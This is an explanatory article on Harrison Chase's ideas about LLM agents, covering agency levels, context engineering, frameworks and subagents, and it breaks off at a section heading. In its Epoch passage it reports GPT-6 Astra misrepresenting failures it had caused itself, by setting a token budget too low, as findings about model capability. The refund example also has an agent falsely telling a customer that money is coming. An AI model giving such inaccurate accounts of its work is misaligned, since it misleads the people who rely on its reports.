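# Harrison Chase on what LLM agents are and how to build them

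## What Chase calls an agent, and why he treats it as a matter of degree

Harrison Chase is the co-founder and chief executive of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building applications on large language models (LLMs), AI models that take in and produce text. He began LangChain in the autumn of 2022 as a side project, a single Python package of perhaps 800 lines. ChatGPT appeared a month later, programmers adopted the package as a quick way to build on LLMs, and Chase and a co-founder started the company in February 2023, according to his *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* (2025). Since then he has regularly published blog posts and given talks on what people should mean by an "agent" and how they should build one.

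Almost everything in those posts relies on the tool call. A language model on its own cannot look anything up. In a 2023 conference talk, *Building Context-Aware Reasoning Applications with LangChain and LangSmith*, Chase showed ChatGPT responding to a question about the weather in San Francisco by explaining that it had no access to current weather. An ordinary program wrapped around the model can solve this. The program sends the model the user's question and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model returns either text for the user or a structured request to run a certain tool with certain inputs. If it requests a tool, the program, not the model, runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a request. Chase explains this cycle clearly in *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture*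 (2023). When he writes that a model "decides" something, he means roughly that the program takes a different path depending on what the model produced.

LangChain's products each handle part of that surrounding program. The LangChain package is a framework, a library of building blocks with one interface to many models, databases and tools. LangGraph, released in early 2024, is lower-level. The developer defines an application as a graph of steps, with branches and loops, and LangGraph tracks the state so that a run can pause for a person or resume after a crash. Deep Agents is a harness, which means an agent that comes ready to run, with default prompts, a planning tool and a file system. These labels are Chase's own, from *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses* (2025), where he concedes that the lines between them are blurry. The commercial product, LangSmith, records every step of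 a run in a trace and supports testing and deployment. In November 2026 investors put $300 million into the company at a valuation of $3 billion, and the money will go into LangSmith, according to *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* (Dina, 2026). Chase's posts usually end by recommending these products, so his advice also promotes his business.

### From "agent" to "agentic"

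In June 2024 Chase opened a series of posts with LangChain's *What is an agent?*, a question he said he heard almost daily. He defined an agent as any system that "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application". Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run, including which branch it takes and when it stops.

He explained the contrast that year in *LangChain's Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, one of his investors. A program that always writes a search query, fetches documents and then writes an answer follows a sequence fixed by its developer. If the model's output determines whether to search at all, and whether to search again after the first results, the sequence varies from one question to the next, and the system has started to become an agent. Other people include tools and memory in their definitions.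 For Chase these follow from the control flow, because a model's choices mostly take effect through tools, and choosing the next step requires some record of the earlier ones.

The definition is short, and a developer can apply it by reading source code. Applied strictly, it also covers a wide range of programs. Suppose a program uses a model to judge whether an email is a complaint, then handles complaints one way and everything else another. The model decides the control flow, so the program counts as an agent. Chase raised this kind of case himself, and acknowledged that people don't usually picture a two-way router when they hear "agent" and that his definition was not perfect.

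Chase's solution came from the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who had just suggested in a tweet that people stop arguing over which systems are true agents and accept that systems can be agentic to different degrees. The adjective lets people describe a system without first deciding whether it is an agent. Ng's reasons had a lot to do with how a field treats new approaches. In his letter *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong*, he recalled that some 20 years earlier, statistics departments had declared that machine learning was not really statistics. He thinks this is one reason the subject grew up mostly in computer science departments.

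Chase adopted the word "agentic" for a different purpose. He wrote that a system is more agentic "the more an LLM decides how the system can ...", and that knowing the degree should guide how a developer builds, runs and tests it. Ng wanted to avoid excluding anyone, and almost any scale can do that, even a vague one. Because Chase wanted to draw engineering conclusions from a system's position on the scale, his scale needs levels with definite meanings.

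### Six levels and one late parcel

The rungs come from a slide in Chase's TED AI talk of October 2023, *The magical AI assistants of the future*. In July 2024, in the post *What is a "cognitive architecture"?*, he connected them to the phrase "cognitive architecture", which he had been using for months. He means the flow of code, prompts and model calls that leads from a user's input to the system's action or reply. He credits the term to Flo Crivello, who created the agent startup Lindy. Readers soon pointed out that cognitive scientists already used the phrase for theories of how the mind is structured and for programs that implement those theories, and Chase added a note at the top of the post acknowledging that their sense is more comprehensive. His own usage doesn't rely on that sense, and he told Sequoia that the phrase was "just a fancy way of saying" what happens between input and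 output.

The levels are ordered by who decides the output of each step, which step comes next, and which steps are available.

| Level | Output of each step | Next step | Available steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | Code | Code |
| Single call | Model, once | Code | Code |
| Chain | Model, several times | Code | Code |
| Router | Model | Model, without loops | Code |
| State machine | Model | Model, with loops | Code |
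| Autonomous agent | Model | Model | Model |

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that a parcel has not come and asks for a refund. A program with no model detects the word "refund" and sends a stored reply with a link to a form. A program with a single model call looks up the order and puts it in a prompt with the shop's refund policy, and the model writes the reply. The model then determines what the customer reads, including whether the reply promises any money, but the program follows the same steps for every message.

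A chain splits the job into steps. One model call turns the message into a search query, the program searches the help pages, and a second call writes a reply from the results. The query affects what information the second call receives, so the model has some influence over the content of the reply even though it has none over the order of the steps.

Chase treats the router as a real change because up to that point the developer knows every step in advance. The model reads the message and picks one branch, once, for late deliveries, billing, or a human colleague. A state machine adds a loop. The model requests the courier's tracking record, and once the record is in the prompt, it picks again whether to check the warehouse, ask the customer to confirm the address, issue the refund, or finish. The developer still lists the moves possible from each state, for example allowing a refund only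 after an identity check, but the number of model calls is in principle unlimited.

At the top level, those lists no longer apply. Suppose the shop has no tracking tool for the courier carrying the parcel. An autonomous agent could write a script that reads the courier's website, save it as a new tool, and add a line to its own instructions about when to use it. Chase's usual example is Voyager, a research system that built a library of reusable skills as it played Minecraft.

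Chains give the developer more control over the sequence of steps, while agents cope better with unexpected input, so Chase does not present the higher levels as better. In the 2023 talk, he warned that the whole scheme might be irrelevant in three months.

### Where the scale gives odd answers

It lasted longer than that, though Chase's use of the word "agent" shifted. Under his June 2024 definition, a router is an agent, but in July he used the word only for the top level, two levels above a router.

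The plain tool-calling loop, with a fixed list of tools and no coded order, is harder to place. In November 2023 Chase put it at the top. OpenAI had just released GPTs and the Assistants API, both loops of this kind, and he counted them as "agents" because the model alone decided the transitions. By his 2024 wording, the same design ranks lower. In the June post, a system in which the model picks the steps and decides when to finish is a state machine. In July, the top level is for systems that begin to set their own available steps and instructions by changing prompts, tools or code, which a loop with a fixed list of tools doesn't do. The top level had combined freedom over the order of steps with freedom over which steps are available. The plain loop gives the model only the first, but by October 2025 Chase was calling that design "synonymous" with agents.

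Ranking by the stock of steps also produces a strange result. If the shop's assistant has one writable file of instructions and adds a note that customers prefer short replies, it has updated its own prompt. It then seems to reach the top level, though all it does is answer questions about parcels. A coding agent that works for hours through a large codebase with fixed tools ranks below it. This ranking can be defended, because an assistant that rewrites its instructions may behave next month in ways that nobody tested today, and its developer should know that. But then the level measures how far behaviour can drift from what the developer wrote, which is a poor guide to how much the system can do. A tool for running code is also hard to rank, because it is one fixed entry in a list but makes nearly any step available.

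*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels, from a "simple processor", whose output has no effect on the program's flow, through router, tool call and multi-step agent to a "fully autonomous agent", which creates and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and their appendix of definitions includes LangChain's. Their scale is nearly the same as Chase's, but it also lists whether the human or the system is in control at each level. They draw the opposite conclusion from his, arguing that risks to people grow with the control they hand over, that the top level has no clear benefit, and that developers should not build it. Taken literally, their table puts every coding agent that writes and runs a script at the top level, although their text narrows the target to code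 "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding agent with well-designed restrictions may stay within those.

A system's place on both ladders depends on what the code leaves open, not on whether a user can veto its actions. Suppose the shop's assistant plans freely, but a clerk must approve every action. The model's output still determines what comes up next, so the system is highly agentic by control flow, even though it cannot send an email on its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a designer intends an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. On this account, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper also gives the opposite case, an agent whose only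 tool is a calculator but which runs unsupervised in the background all day. In the shop, a chain that answers customers overnight, with no way for anyone to step in, is on the third of Chase's six rungs but near the top of the paper's five levels.

The clerk's case does not fit neatly into their levels either, because the agent plans alone but waits for approval every time. At the operator level, an agent's suggestions wait for approval, but the user does the long-term planning. At the approver level, the agent plans alone but waits only when it is blocked or about to take a consequential action. Approval can also offer little protection. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent one click away from earning money carries much the same risk as one that needs no click.

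Chase likened his spectrum to the levels of self-driving cars, but the comparison slightly weakens his case. Driving levels rank a car largely by what the human driver still has to do, and Feng and colleagues ask the same question about software. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote undersea operation and adopts the five user roles for agents.

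Other researchers have stopped drawing a single line between agents and other systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) profiles agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, use five dimensions, one of which is learning and adaptation. The parcel assistant that edits its own instructions would fit easily into either scheme, because it would show some adaptation or autonomy and score low on generality.

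Chase's ladder is easier to apply than all of these because a developer can tell an agent's level from its design, before anything runs. To place an agent by user role, Feng and colleagues propose running it on test tasks with a person or another AI available to help, and increasing the help each round until the agent passes. Chase's version is more useful for choosing how to build the parcel assistant, but it measures the wrong thing for deciding whether to let the assistant issue refunds unsupervised.

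### Do more agentic systems need new tools?

Chase uses the scale mainly to argue that the more agentic a system is, the more it needs new software for building, running, interacting with, testing and monitoring it. He makes this argument several times in the June post, and it is stronger for some of these tasks than for others.

Chase's argument is weakest for building. He argued that a more agentic system gains more from an orchestration framework that properly supports branches and loops. This holds only up to the state machine, because a bare tool-calling loop has hardly any structure to orchestrate. Chase told Sequoia in 2024 that fully autonomous designs are "actually quite simple to build", and a year later he described the overall structure of an agent as just a prompt and tools. The need for this kind of framework seems to peak in the middle of the spectrum, where he said in the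 Sequoia interview that LangChain was concentrating.

Running is a better case, though what matters there is how long the job takes. An hour-long job needs software that saves its progress and resumes after a failure, whether or not a model chose the steps. Chase names Temporal and Inngest as the projects closest to LangGraph, and both are general engines for durable execution that also run programs with no model in them.

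In his 2024 interview, Chase lists three ways that testing LLM applications differs from testing ordinary software. People often compare two outputs side by side instead of marking one as a pass or a fail. A test suite may never reach a 100% pass rate, so developers have to track the rate over time. And humans need to look at the results more often. All three apply even to a single model call, the second rung from the bottom. With more steps, errors compound. If each step goes right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a 14-step run finishes without an error about 49% of the time (0.95 to the 14th power). Real agents can notice a mistake and recover, so this estimate is too pessimistic, but compounding explains why Chase wants developers to run each test several times and to check the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

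His case for monitoring is the strongest, and he put it best in a second interview about 18 months after the first, Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*. With a single call, code determines everything that goes into the model, so a developer facing a bad answer knows what produced it. In a loop, "you don't actually know what the context at step 14 will be", because any of the 13 earlier steps may have pulled in something unforeseen. Developers can't recover that context by reading the source code, so they need a record of the run. This need follows directly from the model's control over what happens next, and it grows as that control grows, as his broader argument requires. Whether recording runs requires a new product is a separate question. Chase thinks that general monitoring services such as Datadog give less insight into individual traces than LangSmith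 does, but he offered no comparison.

### A narrower definition, and a return

In *Not Another Workflow Builder*, published on 7 October 2025, Chase returned to the noun "agent" and wrote that developers had largely settled on a definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The sentence is identical to one that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison had published less than three weeks earlier.

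Willison was sceptical of the word "agent" and had avoided it for years. He had gathered 211 definitions of it on Twitter and used a model to sort them into 13 groups. In June 2025 he repeated a joke by the engineer Solomon Hykes, that an agent is an LLM "wrecking its environment in a loop", and remarked that "tools in a loop" was already the popular version, mentioning Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He adopted the definition in September, in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, and explained its parts. "Tools in a loop" describes the cycle of requesting a tool call, executing it and returning the result. "To achieve a goal" means that the loop has a stopping condition. He considered specifying that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because in some systems another model sets the goal for a subagent. The definition doesn't mention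 memory separately because the earlier steps stay in the conversation.

By this test, neither the two-way router nor any chain is an agent. The definition also returns to a yes-or-no distinction, which Chase had wanted to avoid the year before, and it is unclear whether a state machine qualifies, since it loops but only along transitions that a developer wrote. The definition was also a bit optimistic as a description of how people used the word. Chase was responding to products that OpenAI had launched the day before at its developer conference, and Willison noted with some irritation that the conference's press pack defined an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user".

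Chase's acceptance fits a change in what worked. In November 2023 he wrote that simply running an LLM in a loop was by all accounts too unreliable for serious applications. In the second Sequoia interview he said that this loop had been the core idea of agents all along, but that models had only recently become good enough for it.

In July 2026 LangChain returned to its earlier definition in *What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026), which repeats the control-flow sentence of 2024 almost unchanged, along with the six levels and the three questions. Ou also writes that an agent "is a large language model running in a loop", making the loop the mechanism inside an agent. This conflicts with the rest of the page, where an agent begins at the point the model chooses the next step and a simple router sits at the low end of the spectrum, because a router never loops. By the company's present definition,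 the program that sorts complaints from other email is therefore an agent again, though barely an agentic one.

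## Context engineering: giving the model what it needs at each step

At each call, a model receives only the text that the surrounding program sends. This text, called the context, contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools, the results of earlier tool calls and any documents the program has fetched. Chase thinks most unreliable agents fail because something in the context is missing or garbled, and since June 2025 he has called the work of getting the context right "context engineering".

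In *The rise of "context engineering"* (2025), Chase defines the term as "building dynamic systems" that give a model the information and tools it needs, in a suitable format, so that it can "plausibly accomplish the task". He calls this a system because the context comes from the developer, the user, earlier conversations, tool calls and outside data, and code has to combine them. The system is dynamic because much of the material arrives only during the run, so a developer can't write the whole prompt in advance. The model needs the right information because it can't read minds, and it needs tools when the input alone isn't enough and it has to look something up or take an action. Format matters because a short, descriptive error message helps the model far more than a large blob of JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data, and because the inputs a tool asks for affect whether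 the model can use it.

"Plausibly" is the most useful word in the definition because it gives developers a question to ask after a failure: could the model plausibly have done the task with the context it had? If not, the developer needs to fix the context. Otherwise, the model made a mistake, which needs a different fix.

Chase did not coin the term, and said in 2026 that he wished he had. He based his definition on recent remarks by Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify; Ankur Goyal, founder of the AI testing company Braintrust; and Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The word "plausibly" seems to come from Lütke, who described the skill as providing all the context "for the task to be plausibly solvable by the LLM" in a post that Willison reproduced that month. Chase also recommended *12 Factor Agents*, a guide in which Dex Horthy tells developers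 to "own" their prompts and the way they build context.

Chase described context engineering before he had a name for it. In October 2024, in *Communication is all you need*, he compared a model to a clever new hire who still needs a guidebook, a manager and access to the right software. He blamed most unreliable agents on poorly communicated context and instructions, and the 2025 post repeats that sentence almost word for word, adding tools to the list. The 2024 post also offers a more concrete test, in which developers look at the exact input to the model and ask whether "the smartest human you know" could respond as expected from that alone.

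### One refund, four failures

In the invented example from earlier, an online shop's customer is missing a parcel. The shop refunds lost parcels after ten days without a courier scan, and the last scan was twelve days ago, so she should get her refund.

In the first version of the agent, the prompt contains the general returns policy but not the rule on lost parcels. The agent tells the customer to send the item back. Nobody could have given the right answer from that prompt, so the developer has to add the rule or a search step that fetches it.

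With the rule in place, the agent works out that the shop owes her a refund, but it can't issue one. It writes a kind reply promising money that nobody sends. The agent needs a refund tool, not better wording, along with a description of when to use the tool and what inputs it takes.

Once it has the tool, the agent requests the refund, and the payment system rejects the request because it lacks a reason code. The rejection comes back as 300 lines of JSON with "R-17" somewhere in the middle, and the agent tells the customer that her money is on its way. The developer should rewrite the tool so that it returns one sentence that says the refund failed because the request needs a reason code and lists the valid codes.

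In the last case, the rule, the tool, the courier's record and the format are all correct, but the agent counts nine days since the last scan and refuses. A careful person would have counted twelve, so by Chase's test the model is at fault. The developer can switch to a stronger model or have a clerk check refusals. But the developer could also have ordinary code count the days and put "12 days since last scan" in the prompt. Changing the context can therefore fix a failure that counts as the model's fault, which complicates the larger argument Chase builds on the distinction between model failures and context failures.

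### How often is the context to blame?

Chase argues that a model makes mistakes either because it isn't good enough or because it didn't receive the appropriate context. He thinks the second cause is more common, and increasingly so as models improve. He concludes that context engineering is becoming the most important skill an AI engineer can develop. LangChain's documentation page *Context engineering in agents* still makes this argument in late 2026.

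The two causes are hard to separate. A stronger model with a search tool might have looked up the lost-parcel rule by itself, so either a better model or a better prompt could have prevented that failure too. Developers will blame whichever one they change first. In a loop, each cause can also lead to the other. For example, if the model writes a poor search query at step 3, a document may be missing from its context at step 7. In more agentic systems, the model gathers more of its own context, which makes the two causes even harder to separate.

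Chase gives no figures for how often each occurs. His claim is based on LangChain's experience, and because LangChain sells tools for assembling and inspecting context, it probably hears a lot about that kind of failure.

There is good experimental evidence that context can make a large difference. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and changed only what it received. Their main test was AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate common applications such as email. The model attempted training tasks, reviewed the record of each attempt for lessons, and turned the lessons into short separate notes. Ordinary code merged the notes into a growing playbook, which went into the prompt for new tasks. Across four measures of success, the agent averaged 42.4% with the benchmark's standard prompt, 46.0% with a prompt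 full of worked examples, and 59.4% with the playbook. Even when the model had no correct answers to learn from, the playbook brought the average to 57.2%, because the agent could still see whether its code had run.

A 17-point gain without changing the model supports Chase's view that many failures can be fixed by improving the context. It doesn't show that most can, because nobody knows how many of the remaining failures a better playbook would prevent. The same model wrote the playbook, so with practice and feedback it could supply much of the context it had lacked.

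More context can also do harm. In a test on labelling financial documents, a playbook that the model built up as it worked, without access to the correct answers, lowered its accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues think such playbooks contained misleading lessons. They also examined an earlier method in which the model rewrote all its notes at every step. In one run, a single rewrite shrank the notes from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes.

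Other evidence suggests that a better model improves results most. The hosts of the podcast Justified Posteriors discussed GDPval, an OpenAI paper on how well models do economically valuable work. They were surprised that expert prompt tuning seemed to add only about five percentage points, far less than a newer and larger model did. But prompt tuning is only one part of context engineering, so this is weak evidence about the effect of missing files or tools.

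The research group Epoch AI came closer to testing Chase's comparison with a new hire. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about the same context a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each had one attempt at each task, without human help. The two highest-scoring models met 65% of the graders' criteria on average.

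Several of the faults look like poor judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although it had set the budget itself and so hardly lacked the relevant fact. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. A defender of Chase could reply that a new hire gets feedback and can ask questions, which Chase included in his comparison but Epoch's test left out.

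Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This leaves open how much of the remaining gap better context could close.

Chase's advice to check the context first is sounder than his claim about how often the context is at fault. The advice makes sense even if the model is at fault half the time, because a developer can read and change the context in an afternoon but usually can't retrain the model.

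### Prompt engineering under a new name?

Many programmers responded to the term "context engineering" by pointing out that all the text a model receives is one prompt, and that people were fetching documents and trimming conversation histories long before the practice had this name. Chase agrees with much of this. He calls prompt engineering a subset of context engineering, which he says agent builders had already been doing for a year or two. When asked whether instructions on how an agent should behave are prompt engineering or context engineering, he answers "a bit of both".

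For Chase, context engineering differs from prompt engineering because the engineer has to prepare for data that nobody has seen yet. In the shop, wording the lost-parcel rule is prompt engineering in the old sense. Context engineering also includes writing code that picks this rule out of 200 others when it applies to a message, and puts it beside the courier's latest record. The work is different, but hardly enough to count as a new discipline.

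A harder objection is that if the "right" information is whatever makes the model succeed, Chase is just telling developers to do whatever works. His test of the smartest human partly answers this, because a developer can judge, without looking at the model's output, whether a person could have decided the refund from that page.

The test works well for missing facts and tools but badly for excess, because a patient person can find one rule in 200 pages that a model may overlook. The Decoder's *Shopify CEO and ex-OpenAI researcher agree that context engineering beats prompt engineering* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who warned that too much or irrelevant context can raise costs and lower performance. LangChain's documentation gives a similar warning about too many tools.

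Researchers disagree about how much context to give a model. Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, do better with long and detailed contexts, except on tasks such as the number puzzle Game of 24, where a single reusable rule may be enough. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later method that got better results than theirs with fewer tokens. Its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and they were less useful when the researchers moved them from a strong model to a weak one. Developers therefore have to find the right context for each task and model by trial and measurement, much as they did with prompts.

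### Loops, traces and subagents

Context engineering gets harder when an agent runs in a loop, because developers can't know in advance what the context will be at step 14 and have to read traces to find out. In his January 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Chase said that when someone reports that LangChain's Deep Agents has gone wrong, the company now asks for a trace instead of the code. He said developers also take test cases from traces, and some let a coding agent download the traces, diagnose the fault and propose a fix.

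In the refund case, a trace would show the developer the 300 lines of JSON that the model received just before it promised the refund. It would help less with the miscounted days, because a record of inputs and outputs doesn't explain why the model produced a given output from its input.

A long run also fills the context window, the maximum input a model can take in one call. Agent builders respond with compaction, which usually means replacing older messages with a summary. Chase suggests also saving the full messages in a file, so the agent can look up what the summary left out. Builders can do the same with a very long tool result. He also regards long-term memory as context engineering over a longer period.

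Some agents hand part of a job to a subagent, another model loop with its own context. Typically only the subagent's final message goes back to the main agent. Chase's team saw subagents do a lot of work and then finish with, in effect, "Look at my work above", even though the main agent couldn't see that work. The fix is to tell the subagent that its last message must contain the full answer, and to make sure the main agent passes on everything the subagent needs.

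Yan thinks such losses are a reason to avoid splitting up coding work at all. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with him, compares the process to a game of telephone. His company had published "Don't Build Multi-Agents" in June 2025, within days of an Anthropic post on how it built a research system out of many agents. Chase (2025), in *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, argued that the two posts had a lot in common, since both treat passing on context as the central difficulty. He added that reading is easier to divide among agents than writing. Two agents that read the same page waste some money, but two that write parts of one program may make choices that don't fit together. In Anthropic's system, several subagents do the research and a single agent writes the report.

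Dividing the reading among subagents still requires careful instructions. At first, Anthropic's lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

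Chase's rule is sensible, but it probably matters more whether the agents' decisions can conflict. In the shop, one subagent can check the warehouse while another checks the courier. But if one issues a refund while the other sends a replacement, the shop pays twice, even though neither has written more than a line. Cognition has since moved closer to Chase's position. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), it now accepts extra agents for research or review as long as only one of them writes. LangChain tells developers that a single agent with the right tools and prompt can often do as well as several.

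## Agent frameworks, the dispute with OpenAI, and how much structure models need

If bad context causes most failures, developers need software that lets them see and control what reaches the model. Chase made this his main argument in a dispute with OpenAI in April 2025. In *A practical guide to building agents*, OpenAI briefly criticised frameworks that make developers define every branch, loop and condition in advance as a graph. It argued that these graphs soon become cumbersome as the work gets more dynamic, and that developers often have to learn a special-purpose language to write them. It called its own library, the Agents SDK, more flexible and "code-first". The passage doesn't name a rival, but LangGraph is a framework of this kind. In *How to think about agent frameworks*, Chase (2025) wrote that the passage had angered him at first, and that it treated three separate questions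 as one.

### Three questions in one passage

Agent code can be declarative or imperative. In declarative code, a developer lists the steps and the connections between them, and the framework runs them. In imperative code, the developer writes the instructions in order. A declarative version of the online shop's refund assistant would list the refund step as following the identity check, while an imperative version would use an "if" statement to call the refund function once the customer passes the check. LangGraph mixes the two, because developers declare the connections but write each step as a normal Python or TypeScript function.

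Developers also choose between an orchestration layer and a ready-made agent class. An orchestration layer runs the steps the developer defines and leaves the content of each model call to them. An agent class takes a model, instructions and a list of tools, and runs the loop internally. With a class like the one in OpenAI's SDK, the shop could define an assistant in about five lines. But if the developer wants to cut the courier's record down to the last three scans before each call, and the class has no setting for this, they have to find and change the relevant source code.

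The last choice is between a workflow and a tool-calling loop, and Chase took his definitions of the two from Anthropic. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent the model directs its own process and its use of tools. A workflow for late parcels would always fetch the order, then the tracking record, then the refund policy. An agent with the same tools might check the tracking first, see that a neighbour had signed for the parcel, and never open the policy. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", a term Chase liked because nearly all the systems he sees in production combine the two.

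He preferred this to OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which he found vague. His criticism was slightly unfair, because OpenAI goes on to describe the usual tool-calling loop, and Chase concedes that the two companies mean much the same thing. But they use the word "workflow" differently. For OpenAI, it means any sequence of steps towards a user's goal, including one that an agent works out as it goes.

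Separating the questions defeats OpenAI's main argument. A tool-calling loop fits in a graph with two nodes, one that calls the model and one that runs the tools, plus a conditional connection that either continues the loop or ends it. This graph stays the same size however unpredictable the task is. A workflow with dozens of hand-written branches does become cumbersome as a graph, but it would be just as cumbersome written as "if" statements. Chase's point is less useful as a defence of graphs, though, because a developer who needs only those two nodes can write a short "while" loop instead.

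### Control, and what an agent class hides

Chase says that the more the model decides, the less predictable the system becomes, and that some applications need predictability to satisfy regulators or keep users' trust. He adds that predictability and reliability are related but different. For example, a workflow that always sends the returns policy to people with lost parcels is predictable but unreliable, because it always gives them the wrong answer.

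His other trade-off is between how easy a tool is to start with (its "floor") and how much a developer can build with it (its "ceiling"). Agent classes are easy to start with, but developers soon outgrow them. Workflow frameworks can do far more, but developers have to write much of the logic themselves. Chase presents LangGraph as the way to have both, because it offers ready-made agents and also lets developers work directly with the underlying graph.

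Chase's best evidence against agent classes comes from LangChain's own mistakes. One of its first products was a class that took a model, a prompt and tools. As classes like this gain parameters, developers can eventually hardly tell what goes into the model at a given step. Chase wrote that the design "didn't provide enough control back then, and it doesn't now". In *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability*, Chase (2026) also called the original LangChain arguably too opinionated, and more of an "easy button" for learning than a production tool.

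Chase also asserted in his reply that the Agents SDK lets developers do just 10% of what they can do with LangGraph, but he didn't explain what he was counting. LangGraph can probably reproduce anything in the SDK, since its nodes can hold any code. But developers call the SDK from ordinary Python, so they too can write a fixed sequence or a branch around its agents. They may have to add support for saving state, pausing for a person and recovering from crashes. Chase lists these features as the real value of a framework, and he admits that developers who don't need them all, or would rather build them themselves, may not need one.

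Many leading teams have built their own agent loops instead of using a framework. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agent products, about four million lines in total, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None imported LangChain, LangGraph or any other general-purpose agent framework. Almost all are coding agents, many from specialist teams, and a bank's IT department might reasonably choose differently. Still, the developers who care most about controlling context seem to write the loop by hand.

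### The case for leaving it to the model

OpenAI's guide offers little argument for giving models less structure, but Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, supplied one in its account of the dispute, which described a "Big Model" camp and a "Big Workflows" camp. People who work closely with the large labs have seen a new model make hundreds of hours of workflow tuning obsolete overnight. They connect this with the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a task. Hyung Won Chung, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, similarly argued that added structure helps in the short term but tends to lose as models scale up. Latent Space's examples included the Deep Research products from OpenAI and Google, which relied on very little workflow engineering.

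Old structure can also hold a better model back. Suppose the shop still uses its router from 2024, when models couldn't handle deliveries and billing together. A later model could easily help a customer whose parcel is late and who was charged twice for it. But the router sends her to the deliveries branch, where the model has no billing tools.

Latent Space thought Chase's position was balanced because he wanted developers to have both designs available. OpenAI also advised readers to check that they needed an agent, since "a deterministic solution may suffice". The two sides mainly disagreed about how much structure models still needed, and Chase has made several forecasts about that.

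### Chase's forecasts and what happened

In mid-2024, Sequoia Capital asked Chase whether hand-built architectures were a stopgap. He granted that if models became very good at planning, the best design might be a plain loop with all the rules in the prompt. He doubted this would happen, because asking a model what comes after step A is inefficient if the answer is always step B, and a company will want B to follow reliably. He expected models to absorb elaborate but generic routines, such as writing a plan or reviewing their own work, but expected routines specific to one company's business to stay outside the model.

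By April 2025 Chase thought the loop would be enough for some applications, but probably only with a model trained on plenty of data close to the task. OpenAI had trained a model for Deep Research, and the labs train heavily on code, so Deep Research and coding agents could use a plain loop. He expected most company tasks to be too unusual for this, since Airbnb, Klarna and Rakuten each handle customer support in their own way.

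This soon looked too cautious. In his January 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Chase said that around June or July 2025 his team had noticed that Claude Code, Deep Research and the general-purpose agent Manus were all succeeding with the same simple loop. He now saw it working in financial research and in diagnosing software outages, at least for first drafts that a person checks. AutoGPT, an agent that became very popular in 2023 and then faded, had used the same loop. According to VentureBeat's *LangChain's CEO argues that better models alone won't get your AI agent*, Chase thinks AutoGPT failed because models were still "below the threshold of usefulness".

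Developers moved companies' particular rules into tools and instructions. In 2024 the shop's ten-day rule for lost parcels might have been a branch in a graph, but now it can be a sentence in the prompt. Chase says the complexity is the same, only in natural language. The loop can also address his worry about guarantees, because the refund tool can contain ordinary code that rejects any request without a completed identity check, whatever order the model tries the steps in.

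In October 2025, the day after OpenAI launched a visual workflow builder, Chase predicted that such products would lose ground for both simple and complex tasks. For simple tasks, he argued, a prompt and some tools are easier to set up than a diagram and were becoming reliable enough. For complex tasks, he said, the diagram becomes a tangle of boxes and arrows, and code works better, especially now that models can write it. His prediction is plausible, but he gave no figures and acknowledged that several visual builders had found a real market. He also noted the irony that he had defended workflows against OpenAI six months earlier. His complaint about tangled diagrams is close to what OpenAI had written about graphs.

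The need for predictability has held up best among Chase's 2024 reasons for doubting the loop. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital talk, *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*, he said financial firms often find LangChain's Deep Agents far too scary and ask for a custom architecture they can control.

### What a harness adds to the loop

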